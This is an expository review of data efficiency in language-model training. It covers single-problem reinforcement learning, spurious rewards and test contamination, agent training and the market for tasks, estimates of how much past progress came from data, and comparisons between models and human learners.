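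The model's accuracy on its only training problem was close to 100% before step 100, yet its test scores continued to improve. In a group with seven correct responses and one wrong one, the wrong response still provides a training signal. Wang and colleagues also gave the model a bonus for varied output, which helped produce such groups. Late in training, its responses to the training problem mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained readable.

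For other models, one problem was a less complete substitute for the dataset. The table shows average scores on the six tests, using the sail problem for every single-problem run:

| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the full gain from one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
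| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |

The share was highest for the two models that Alibaba had trained specifically for mathematics. The last model in the table, which had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's output, gained the least from one problem relative to the full set. Its scores began to fall after about 100 steps of training on one problem but improved for longer with 4 or 16 problems.

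*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects works better still. It also reports better results than with larger datasets, and attributes this to the range of skills the problem requires.

### What the model could already do

The main objection to treating Wang and colleagues' result as data-efficient learning is that the single problem only brought out an existing reasoning ability. They conclude that the base model already had this ability. One problem about a sail cannot teach the geometry and probability that MATH500 also tests, so the model must have learned them earlier. Alibaba had trained the Qwen2.5-Math models on over a trillion tokens of mathematical text.

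Some of the gain came from fixing how the model presented its answers. Before training, it sometimes repeated fragments of text and never gave a final answer, so it was marked wrong even if it could do the calculation. Wang and colleagues found that correcting such habits explains much of the gain from training on some single problems, and a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full dataset.

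They also varied the answer that earned a reward for the sail problem:

| Rewarded answer | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| 12.7 (correct) | 73.4% | 17.9% |
| 12.8 (slightly wrong) | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| A number that the model never gives | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| None, only the bonus for varied output | 63.4% | 8.8% |

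Without any reward for correct answers, the model still achieved about 70% of the best run's gain on MATH500, but only about a fifth of it on the harder AIME. Much of the improvement on MATH500 is therefore weak evidence of learning from the problem, though the AIME results suggest that a roughly correct reward matters.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with a full training set. Rewarding responses at random raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards favour no particular answer, but GRPO's limit on probability changes can reinforce the model's existing habits. This model often wrote its reasoning as Python code and was more accurate when it did, and training made the habit more common. Random rewards did not improve Llama or OLMo models by similar amounts.

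The model may also have been trained on the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The Qwen model did this for none of the problems published after its release. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked, and only correct rewards reliably improved performance on them.

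Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole single-problem result. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math before the 2025 AIME took place, and training on the best single problem still raised the model's score on that exam from 4.6% to as much as 10.8%, compared with 11.3% after training on the full dataset. However, the exam has only 30 questions, so the single-problem gain is about two more correct answers.

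### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue and colleagues tested the broader objection in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning that raises the success rate to 50% makes the model far more useful, but the base model could already find the solution. Yue and colleagues found that base models matched their trained versions when both had enough attempts. NVIDIA researchers responded in *ProRL* (2025) by training for much longer on more varied problems. Their small model then solved some tasks that its base model had failed in every attempt.

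In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning changes the content of a model's responses. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, after removing any that duplicated the 2022 or 2023 AIME tests. Its accuracy with one attempt on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They first tested whether sampling the base model's high-probability responses more often could match this. The sampling method raised the model's MATH500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, well below the 84.4% reached after reinforcement learning, and brought no consistent gain on AIME.

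Next, they had the base model write each response, but wherever the trained model preferred a different next token, they used that token instead. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised AIME accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. Fixed rules for adding words such as "Wait", which often comes before a model checks its work, could not replace the trained model's later choices.

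The base model could therefore carry out most of the reasoning but needed help with a few decisions. A few problems may be enough for reinforcement learning because it has to change only those decisions. Each inserted word affected everything after it, and the base model's responses became nearly twice as long.

The experiment also gives some support to Yue and colleagues' concern about variety. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. But Zhang and colleagues' training also raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 46.2% to 59.3% on MATH500, so an unusual Qwen model cannot be the only reason such training works.

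### Agents that learn more from each attempt

Rollouts take more compute when a model acts as an agent, for example by searching through a program, editing it and running tests. One attempt can take dozens of actions and end in a single reward. Soatto (2026) points out in *MURPHY* that GRPO suits such tasks poorly because it treats a response and its final reward as an isolated pair. MURPHY uses the feedback between attempts at a programming task and gives earlier attempts some of the credit for a later success.

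Amazon has made data efficiency a goal for this kind of training. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* lists stable, sample-efficient learning as a core problem in training agents to operate websites, alongside building practice environments and checking success. *Toward sample-efficient agentic post-training* (Golatkar, 2026), also from Amazon, gives developers five lessons on getting more from each training run.

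In *Arctic-SWE*, the data company Snowflake trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix bugs, using an existing set of tasks. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs, rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. Another system, FrogNano, had reached 61.5% with about six times as many rollouts, or attempts at tasks. FrogNano also generates new tasks during training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

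To find faults in the method, Snowflake trained a model repeatedly on only 160 tasks that it could sometimes solve. With two public training programs, the model's success rate rose to about 70% and then fell substantially. One cause was that the surrounding software repaired badly formed commands, so an attempt could succeed despite its errors, and training reinforced the errors. Snowflake then ended each attempt with no reward at the first such error. It also fixed problems in how the training system handled data.

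Snowflake also checked the tasks and found that nearly a third of those in three public datasets would accept a wrong repair. Removing or correcting such tasks raised the score from 62.0% to 65.0%. The rules of Go always identify the winner correctly, but the reliability of a programming task depends on tests that someone has to write and check.

### The market for training tasks

Developers can generate rollouts themselves, but they also pay for tasks and ways to grade them. Patel describes companies that hire legal experts, management consultants and word-processing specialists to write examples and marking criteria. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, that a model may need hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task, and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year. He does not say how many tasks developers buy.

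The leading American developers do not publish totals either. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year. At assumed prices of $1,000 and $10,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million or 100,000 tasks, respectively. Prices vary, and one environment can contain many tasks.

Companies that publish more about their training give some idea of its scale. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* reports that the company trained its Nemotron 3 Super model with 37 datasets, 21 checking programs and about 1.2 million rollouts. That is fewer rollouts than Wang and colleagues used for one mathematics problem, though an agent's rollout can be much longer. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks, many of which its own systems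 generated.

A small set of tasks can still help a weak agent. Scale AI, which sells training data, used 3,000 of its own tasks to train a 14-billion-parameter model to use tools such as calendars and databases. *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of test tasks the model passed rose from 7.7% to 17.3% under the stricter of two pass marks. Each training task came with detailed criteria, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each attempt met them. The figure of 3,000 therefore excludes both the model's attempts during training and the human data used to train the judge.

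## How much of past progress is due to data

Since 2012, developers of language models have enlarged their models, collected more text, filtered it better and improved their training methods, often all in the same year. Several research groups have tried to estimate how much each change contributed. Their estimates differ widely, partly because the groups count data differently.

### Three meanings of the claim

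The claim that progress depends mainly on data can mean three things. It can mean that most of the improvement between two dates would not have happened if developers had kept using the older data. It can mean that current systems could not do what they do without large amounts of data. Or it can mean that spending money on more or better data would now improve performance more than spending the same amount on computation or research.

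One of these claims can be true while another is false. AlexNet needed photographs to learn to classify them, but new data contributed nothing to the later gains of networks that learned only from the same photographs. Even if data produced a large share of past gains, the next investment in data isn't guaranteed a large return. For example, if better filtering of the web produced most of the past improvement, developers may already have found most of the good pages.

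### Estimates from published results

Researchers can estimate how much each input contributed to past gains by fitting a formula to the published results of many models. One input's contribution can depend on which others are already in place, so they average it over the possible orders of adding the inputs. Suppose a new method alone raises a score from 40 to 45, new data alone raise it to 50, and both together raise it to 65. The data add 10 points if they come first and 20 if they come after the method, an average of 15. The method adds 5 or 15, an average of 10. These averages are called Shapley values, and the data's share is 15 of the 25 points gained, or 60%.

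Erdil and Besiroglu applied this approach to image classifiers in 2022. They credited better methods with 25–70% of the gains, more computation with 30–55% and more data with 10–30%. Most of the better methods helped networks use computation, rather than data, more efficiently.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for language models published between 2012 and 2023. They collected results for over 400 models and had enough information to use 231. All the results measure how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection. Their formula starts from Chinchilla's but replaces the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D with effective amounts that grow as methods improve:

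effective model size = N × e^(g × t)

effective data = D × e^(h × t)

t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are rates of progress estimated from the results. If h were 0.69, the same amount of text would count for twice as much each year. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so g + h is the rate of progress in computational efficiency. In the preferred fit, the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

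Continued from 2014 to 2023, a rate of this kind amounts to a 22,000-fold saving. Developers increased the computation itself about a million-fold in the same period. Ho and colleagues then used Shapley values to divide the improvement between pairs of models:

| From | To | Larger models | More data | Better use of model size | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
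| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Transformer, 2018 | Gopher | 56.1% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

Recurrent networks process text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier tokens. The LSTM is an improved version that keeps information for longer.

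More data accounts for 32% of the improvement between the 2012 network and GPT-3. Including better use of data raises the figure to 49%. A model may need fewer tokens because the text is better or because a better training method lets it learn more from the same text, and Ho and colleagues state that their formula can't separate these two causes.

The division between model size and data is also unstable. The research organisation Epoch AI, where several of the paper's authors worked, notes in a 2026 review that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the efficiency gain from data to model size. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at a given time. According to the same review, Parker Whitfill has shown that this assumption could bias the estimates, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower.

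### Gains that grow with computation

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests individual methods by removing newer components from small transformers and measuring how much more computation the models then need to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half of the computation. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the complete modern transformer saved only 7.9-fold at the loss used for the comparison.

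The advantage of the transformer over the LSTM grew with computation, however. By extending the fitted curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team arrived at this breakdown:

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From large models with little text to smaller models with more text | 3.7 | 16% |
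| Other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

A logarithmic scale is suitable because the factors multiply. Two changes account for 88% of the total. After developers switched to transformers, the measured gain over LSTMs kept rising as they spent more on computation, even if they invented nothing new.

The move to smaller models was partly a change in the amount of data. Until 2022, many developers followed a recommendation by Kaplan and colleagues to spend most additional computation on model size. With the formulas in the paper, that rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The Chinchilla rule can reach the same loss with about 3 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens:

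old rule: 6 × 50 billion × 43 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

Chinchilla rule: 6 × 3.2 billion × 182 billion ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The compute multiplier is 3.7, but the data-efficiency factor is 43/182, or about 0.24. This improvement in method therefore required about four times as much text. One could reasonably attribute the improvement to either the better method or the additional data.

The total of 3,360 is uncertain because the largest transformers in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. If the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be between 485 and 35,860, even with curves that still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. The team also did not compare training texts, but it cites other researchers' results suggesting that most older web collections differ by at most a factor of three in the computation they save. Better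 data could therefore explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between this total and Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000.

### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, adjusted for guessing. Their regression is

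ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

where C is training computation. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures the advantages of particular companies, and the remainder is specific to each model. Ten times as much computation would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

The best adjusted score rose from 30.2% in the first part of the period, by Llama 2 70B, to 84.6% at the end, by GPT-4.5. Training computation had grown about 5,000-fold, which would by itself predict slightly more than the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance among the leading models to computation. Across all 809 models, however, computation explains only 32% of the differences in performance, and factors specific to individual models explain nearly half.

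Mertens and colleagues calculate computation as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so every additional training token counts as computation. If model size and data had grown by equal factors, a 5,000-fold increase in computation would include about 70 times as many tokens. The regression cannot separate the effects of model size and data, so it does not show that data contributed at most 10–20% at the frontier.

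The other effects include better text. Microsoft, for example, appears to use computation about 60 times more efficiently than small developers. Its Phi models learn from filtered and model-written text, so better data may explain part of this advantage, but so may better training methods. Outsiders estimated the computation figures for some leading proprietary models, although leaving these models out did not change the general pattern.

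These studies therefore place the same changes in different categories:

| Study | More tokens count as | Better text counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | More data | Better use of data, together with better methods |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Computation, or a better method when the balance changes | An outside estimate of at most 3 times, left out of the total |
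| Mertens and colleagues | Computation | Shared progress, or an advantage of a developer or model |

### Old and new recipes with old and new text

A more direct test is to train models with old methods on new text and with new methods on old text. An experiment from September 2026 did this, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites it as a sign that newer datasets could have a larger effect than older comparisons suggest. The experiment used one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and include the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The collections run from OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the wider web.

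They trained models with five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and searched for the best model size at each. All models used the same tokens and the same maximum input length. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Loss on held-out text, the more usual measure, would have favoured whichever training collection most resembled that text. A reader objected that they should have used generative perplexity, in which a separate model judges how natural the generated text is.

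At 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 text had a compute multiplier of 12.0 over the 2019 text, and the 2025 recipe had a multiplier of 3.7 over the 2019 recipe. The multiplier from better text was therefore about three times the multiplier from better methods.

The gain from text reflects its quality, not its quantity. At 20 tokens per parameter, computation is 6 × N × 20N, so a budget of 10^19 FLOP pays for a model with about 290 million parameters and

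20 × √(10^19 / 120) ≈ 5.8 billion tokens

OpenWebText, the smallest collection, contains about 9 billion tokens, which was enough to train on without repeating any text. Models trained on the newer collections used about the same number of tokens, so the larger size of those collections didn't help. Training with more than about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP would need more tokens than OpenWebText contains, and the larger collections would then have an advantage in quantity too.

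#### Whether the two gains are independent

The experimenters conclude that the gains from text and recipes are mostly independent of each other. They ran each of the 49 combinations of recipe and text collection once, at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. Adding a fixed number of points for each recipe to a fixed number for each collection explained 88% of the variation in the scores.

Their compute multipliers suggest otherwise. Independent gains should multiply to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. When the experimenters compared the 2019 recipe and text directly with the 2025 recipe and text, they found a gain of 1.57 times a year, which over six years is

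1.57^6 ≈ 15

The top of the error range, 1.65 a year, gives only about 20. So the two improvements together save about a third as much as they would if they were independent.

An invented example shows why a high percentage of explained variation can hide such an overlap:

| | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 30 | 38 |
| New recipe | 34 | 39 |

The new recipe adds four points with the old text but only one with the new text, so it loses three quarters of its benefit. A model that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each text still explains about 96% of the variation, because most of the variation comes from the large difference between the texts. In the real experiment, noise may also account for part of the shortfall.

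#### Limits of the experiment

The result depends on the tests. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText. Such material may not help much with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and tests of coding or law could have favoured The Pile. The experiment also does not measure the value of newly collected text, model-written text or examples from paid experts, because most of the newer collections are selections from Common Crawl.

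Larger models could change the balance in either direction. The BETR experiments showed that the best filters become less strict as computation grows, so the 12-fold gain may shrink. The benefits of better recipes may grow, because some of the newer components mainly keep large training runs stable or make long inputs practical, and these are of little use in a model with 290 million parameters. The experimenters tuned few settings other than the learning rate, and they expect the uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars indicate.

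### The case that data drove past gains

The argument that data are the main driver of progress rests on three claims: past gains came from data, weaker developers catch up by copying data, and leading developers spend billions on data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data in recent years. He thinks developers have instead broadened and improved the training data. He counts reinforcement learning as part of this because it uses computation to find good responses and then trains the model on them.

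Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best version of the argument that much of past progress came from better data. Developers used to train models on almost uncurated web pages, and now use processed and often model-written text aimed at the tasks they want models to do. Supporters also point out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, though their architectures are nearly the same.

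The 2026 experiment supports this for small models and easy tests. However, methods have also improved on fixed data, as in the one-hour track of the NanoGPT Slowrun. In reinforcement learning, Dorner (2021), cited by Ho and colleagues, analyzed learning curves for Atari games and simulated robots and found that the experience an agent needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months. The 500-fold reduction on Atari between 2015 and 2021 corresponds to a halving about every eight months. An agent collects its own experience in these environments, so better dataset curation cannot explain the gain.

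Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress into better learning algorithms, methods that make long inputs practical, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that he does not think efficiency measures capture well. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency by at most about a factor of ten since 2018.

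As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs about $73, a reduction of roughly 600 times. He suggests this division:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 8 (better data) = 600

Excluding the hardware, the reduction is 100-fold, and better data account for 45% of it on a logarithmic scale. He guessed these factors to show that his account is plausible, and he says he has no experience training language models. A commenter on his post objected that he relied on tests of six innovations when the field has produced more than 40. One of the researchers who ran those tests replied that many of the newer methods fall outside the period they studied.

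One case in the same discussion fits both explanations. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much computation as two families of models from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag. The commenter saw this as evidence of better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books, and that its settings might also have been better tuned. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without training Gopher's design on the other models' text.

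The share of progress credited to data also depends on how progress is measured. Byrnes argues that better training data do little to improve predictions of a fixed text such as Wikipedia but raise benchmark scores a lot. Filtered data could therefore explain much of the recent rise in benchmark scores but little of the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues estimated from how well models predict text.

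### How weaker developers catch up

Patel cites an Epoch estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best proprietary ones. He argues that the gap is small because developers can train on the answers of a rival's public model, but cannot copy its training settings or architectural details in the same way. If those hidden methods drove progress, others would find it harder to catch up.

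Distillation can save a lot of computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an early language model, using about 3% of the computation used to train BERT. But a strong model's answers reflect everything that made it strong, including its methods and computation. Distillation therefore shows that data can transfer an ability, but it doesn't show that the ability first came from better data. It also can't explain how the leading model got ahead.

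Ordinary improvements in software could make catching up easy as well. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, through better methods and data together, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. After four months, the reduction would be

10^(4/12) ≈ 2.2

A developer who shares in these improvements could then match a four-month-old model with less than half the original computation. If the improvement were threefold a year, the developer would need about 70% of the original computation. Methods also spread through papers, published code and employees who change jobs. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared by all developers cut the computation needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period they studied. This shared progress can include public datasets as well as methods,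 so the estimate does not settle the dispute either.

Patel's argument explains why small gaps can persist when developers keep their best methods secret. The length of the gap alone is weak evidence, so researchers could test the argument by comparing developers that train on a rival's outputs with similar ones that don't.

### What spending on data shows

Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had over $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Developers presumably spend this much because they expect the data to improve their models.

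This is evidence about the return on more data now, not about the share of past gains that came from data. A low price doesn't mean that an input contributed little. Much of the web text used to train earlier models cost little to collect, but those models could not have existed without it.

To learn about returns from spending, one needs to know the whole budget. In a simple economic model, performance depends on

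C^a × D^b

where C is the computation and D the data that a developer buys at fixed prices. The developer gets the best result by spending on computation and data in the ratio a to b. If 10% of this spending goes to data, a 1% increase in data is worth only a ninth as much as a 1% increase in computation. If the split is half and half, the two are worth the same. Real developers also buy data that are useful for only one task, so the ratio could differ a lot between skills.

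Outsiders do not know how much of past progress is due to data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this one of the biggest gaps in the public evidence and ask companies to publish the shares of their research spending that go to people, data and different uses of computation. They also list a shortage of high-quality data as a possible limit on future progress, but cite a finding by Ho and colleagues that most better methods work as if they increased the amount of data. If such progress continues, models will learn more from the same amount of text, though part of that gain may come from better text.

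Recent progress gives some support to the view that better data still improves models. Epoch AI observes that models became more capable in the year before its review without much growth in training computation. Gains that appear only at larger scale cannot easily explain this, and Epoch considers better data the likelier cause. It concludes that both explanations matter, but that neither clearly accounts for the measured rate of progress. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have improved a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar.

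### When inputs need each other

Some improvements can't be divided naturally between data and methods. For example, GRPO and mathematics problems with known answers are each much more useful with the other. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that it is therefore difficult to say which caused more of their combined progress. The commenter would also count text written by a model as an algorithmic improvement, because a better algorithm produces better text. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, which would count as better data under Patel's definition.

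The same difficulty affects the 2026 experiment, even though its categories are clear. If the multipliers of 12.0 and 3.7 both describe improvements on the 2019 starting point, the order of the changes makes a large difference:

| Order | Gain from text | Gain from recipe | Share of text on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | 12.0 | 15 / 12.0 ≈ 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipe first | 15 / 3.7 ≈ 4.1 | 3.7 | 52% |

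Better text accounts for 72% of the saving in this experiment when its share is averaged over both orders of counting the improvements (the Shapley average). Its share is more than half in either order, but the exact figure depends on which order is used, and the measurements don't determine which to use.

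## How models compare with human learners

People learn a language, and much else, from far fewer words than developers use to train a language model. Much greater data efficiency is therefore possible, and the size of the difference gives a rough idea of how much models could still improve.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, this adds up to about 210 million words by the age of 18, in line with his figure of 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of frontier models, the most capable ones, at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. For 10 and 100 trillion, the ratios are

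10 trillion / 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion / 200 million = 500,000

### Why the published ratios differ

Published ratios run from a thousand to a million. The figure of a thousand comes from a 2026 conversation among leaders of Google's Gemini project. It is sometimes credited to Jeff Dean, but The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* attributes it to his colleague Noam Shazeer. The transcript's speaker labels are not fully reliable, since they attribute the same joke to two people.

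Shazeer compared "trillions" of words for a model with a billion for a person. At Patel's rate, a person would take roughly 80 years to reach a billion words, so Shazeer counted a whole lifetime, while Patel stopped at adulthood. Using a billion words and 10 trillion tokens would raise the ratio to 10,000.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, which reports on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, states that models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than children. Developers have since enlarged their training sets. Patel gives one of the highest estimates, close to a million times, but his own figures support at most about half that. The startup Flapping Airplanes estimates 100,000 to a million times, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*.

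None of these ratios is a data-efficiency factor, because such a factor compares how much data two learners need to reach the same result, and models and people reach different results. A frontier model can answer questions in dozens of languages and in more fields than any person could study, yet it fails at some things that people find easy. The choice of test could even reverse the comparison. Language models from 2022 already predicted the next token better than people do, so no amount of reading would bring a person to their level on that test.

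Patel argues that the gap is real and that larger models cannot close it. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that developers could close most of the rest with known methods and more computation. The main disagreement is over what should count as a person's training data.

### Evolution and the genome

Neural networks usually start with random weights, while people start with brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. One could count that evolution as earlier training.

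The genome, however, is too small to hold a trained network the size of a frontier model. It has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 0.75 gigabytes. Patel assumes that a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up 5,000 gigabytes, over 6,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have passed on trained connections the way a developer copies a model file. Patel thinks evolution produced something more compact, such as good settings for learning and good goals to learn from.

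The LessWrong essay considers innate rewards such as curiosity, hunger and social approval. Curiosity rewards helped Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, though it played for far longer than the two-hour Atari limit. The essay casts more doubt on the idea that the brain has a much better learning rule than gradient descent, because the alternatives biologists have proposed suit the brain's slow, noisy hardware and do not do better on computer processors.

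Finding even a short set of instructions can take a great deal of experience. Each animal's life was one trial in evolution's search, and the figure of 200 million words excludes those trials, just as Atari 100k excludes the play that developers used to tune an agent. Developers would not need to repeat the whole search if they could find the important instructions another way.

Patel also replies that even if pretraining makes up for evolution, it does not explain why a pretrained model still needs so many examples of each new skill. An educated person, by comparison, does not need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

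### Sight, hearing and the other senses

Children also see, hear and touch things while they learn words. The LessWrong essay estimates how much visual information reaches a child's brain by the age of 12, assuming a million fibres in each optic nerve, 10 bits per second per fibre, and 1.2 times as much information from two eyes as from one:

10^6 × 10 × 1.2 × (2 × 10^8 waking seconds) = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

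For a text collection of 40 trillion tokens, with about 4 bits of information in each, the total is

4 × 10^13 × 4 = 1.6 × 10^14 bits

By this count the child receives 15 times more data than the model. The count uses a rate per fibre based on measurements of guinea pig retinas. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar calculation in 2024 with a much higher rate, and extending it to age 12 gives a ratio of about 170.

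Most of this information is repetitive, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. The essay says it does not correct for such repetition over longer periods. Patel estimates all sensory experience up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 4 bits per token, the essay's visual stream alone would equal 600 trillion tokens, at least several hundred times Patel's estimate.

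People who lack a sense provide a better test than either calculation. Patel points out that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes, replying to the essay, says the same of people who are both deaf and blind, and estimates from memory that over 99% of sensory data is visual. If so, a child blind from birth receives about 2.4 × 10^13 bits through the other senses, roughly a seventh the size of the text collection, and still learns to speak and reason.

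This argument depends on how much data the other senses carry. The essay guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might together provide as much as vision. If so, a blind child would still receive far more data than the model. But blindness would also remove half the data with little effect on general ability, so the quantity of sensory data seems a poor explanation of human learning. Patel also says that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. He gives no measurement, and a child with signing parents may see plenty of language.

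### The number of connections in the brain

The brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 10 to 30 times larger than a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The LessWrong essay argues that evolution had to favor a large brain, despite the energy it uses, because a short life limits how much data an animal can collect and a large brain learns more from each experience.

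Using a larger model would probably save little training data compared with the gap between models and humans. Under the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model could reduce the data needed only about tenfold, if the original model was compute-optimal. With the formula's re-fitted constants, a model 15 times larger could match the original with about a quarter of the data. That would reduce a ratio of model to human data of 50,000 to about 13,000.

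A synapse may do more or less than a parameter. Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2021 that a network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single nerve cell. Byrnes objects that much of this biological detail may have no useful function. The brain's learning could also follow a different scaling law, as Patel concludes.

### New skills on top of old experience

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel contrasts this with the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed for self-driving cars. But according to the LessWrong essay, the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move.

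Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. When they changed a simple platform game so that players could not recognise its objects by appearance, people took over 20 minutes to finish it, compared with under two minutes for the original. Removing cues of this kind from a smaller game had little effect on a reinforcement learning agent, because it had never relied on them.

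Patel says the gap in driving remains three to four orders of magnitude even if one counts the teenager's whole life. A rough calculation partly supports him. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Tesla customers have driven 10 billion miles with its assisted-driving system, which at an average of 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's total. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles without a driver, which at the same speed is only about 70 times the teenager's total, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Not every mile becomes training data, so these ratios are only a guide.

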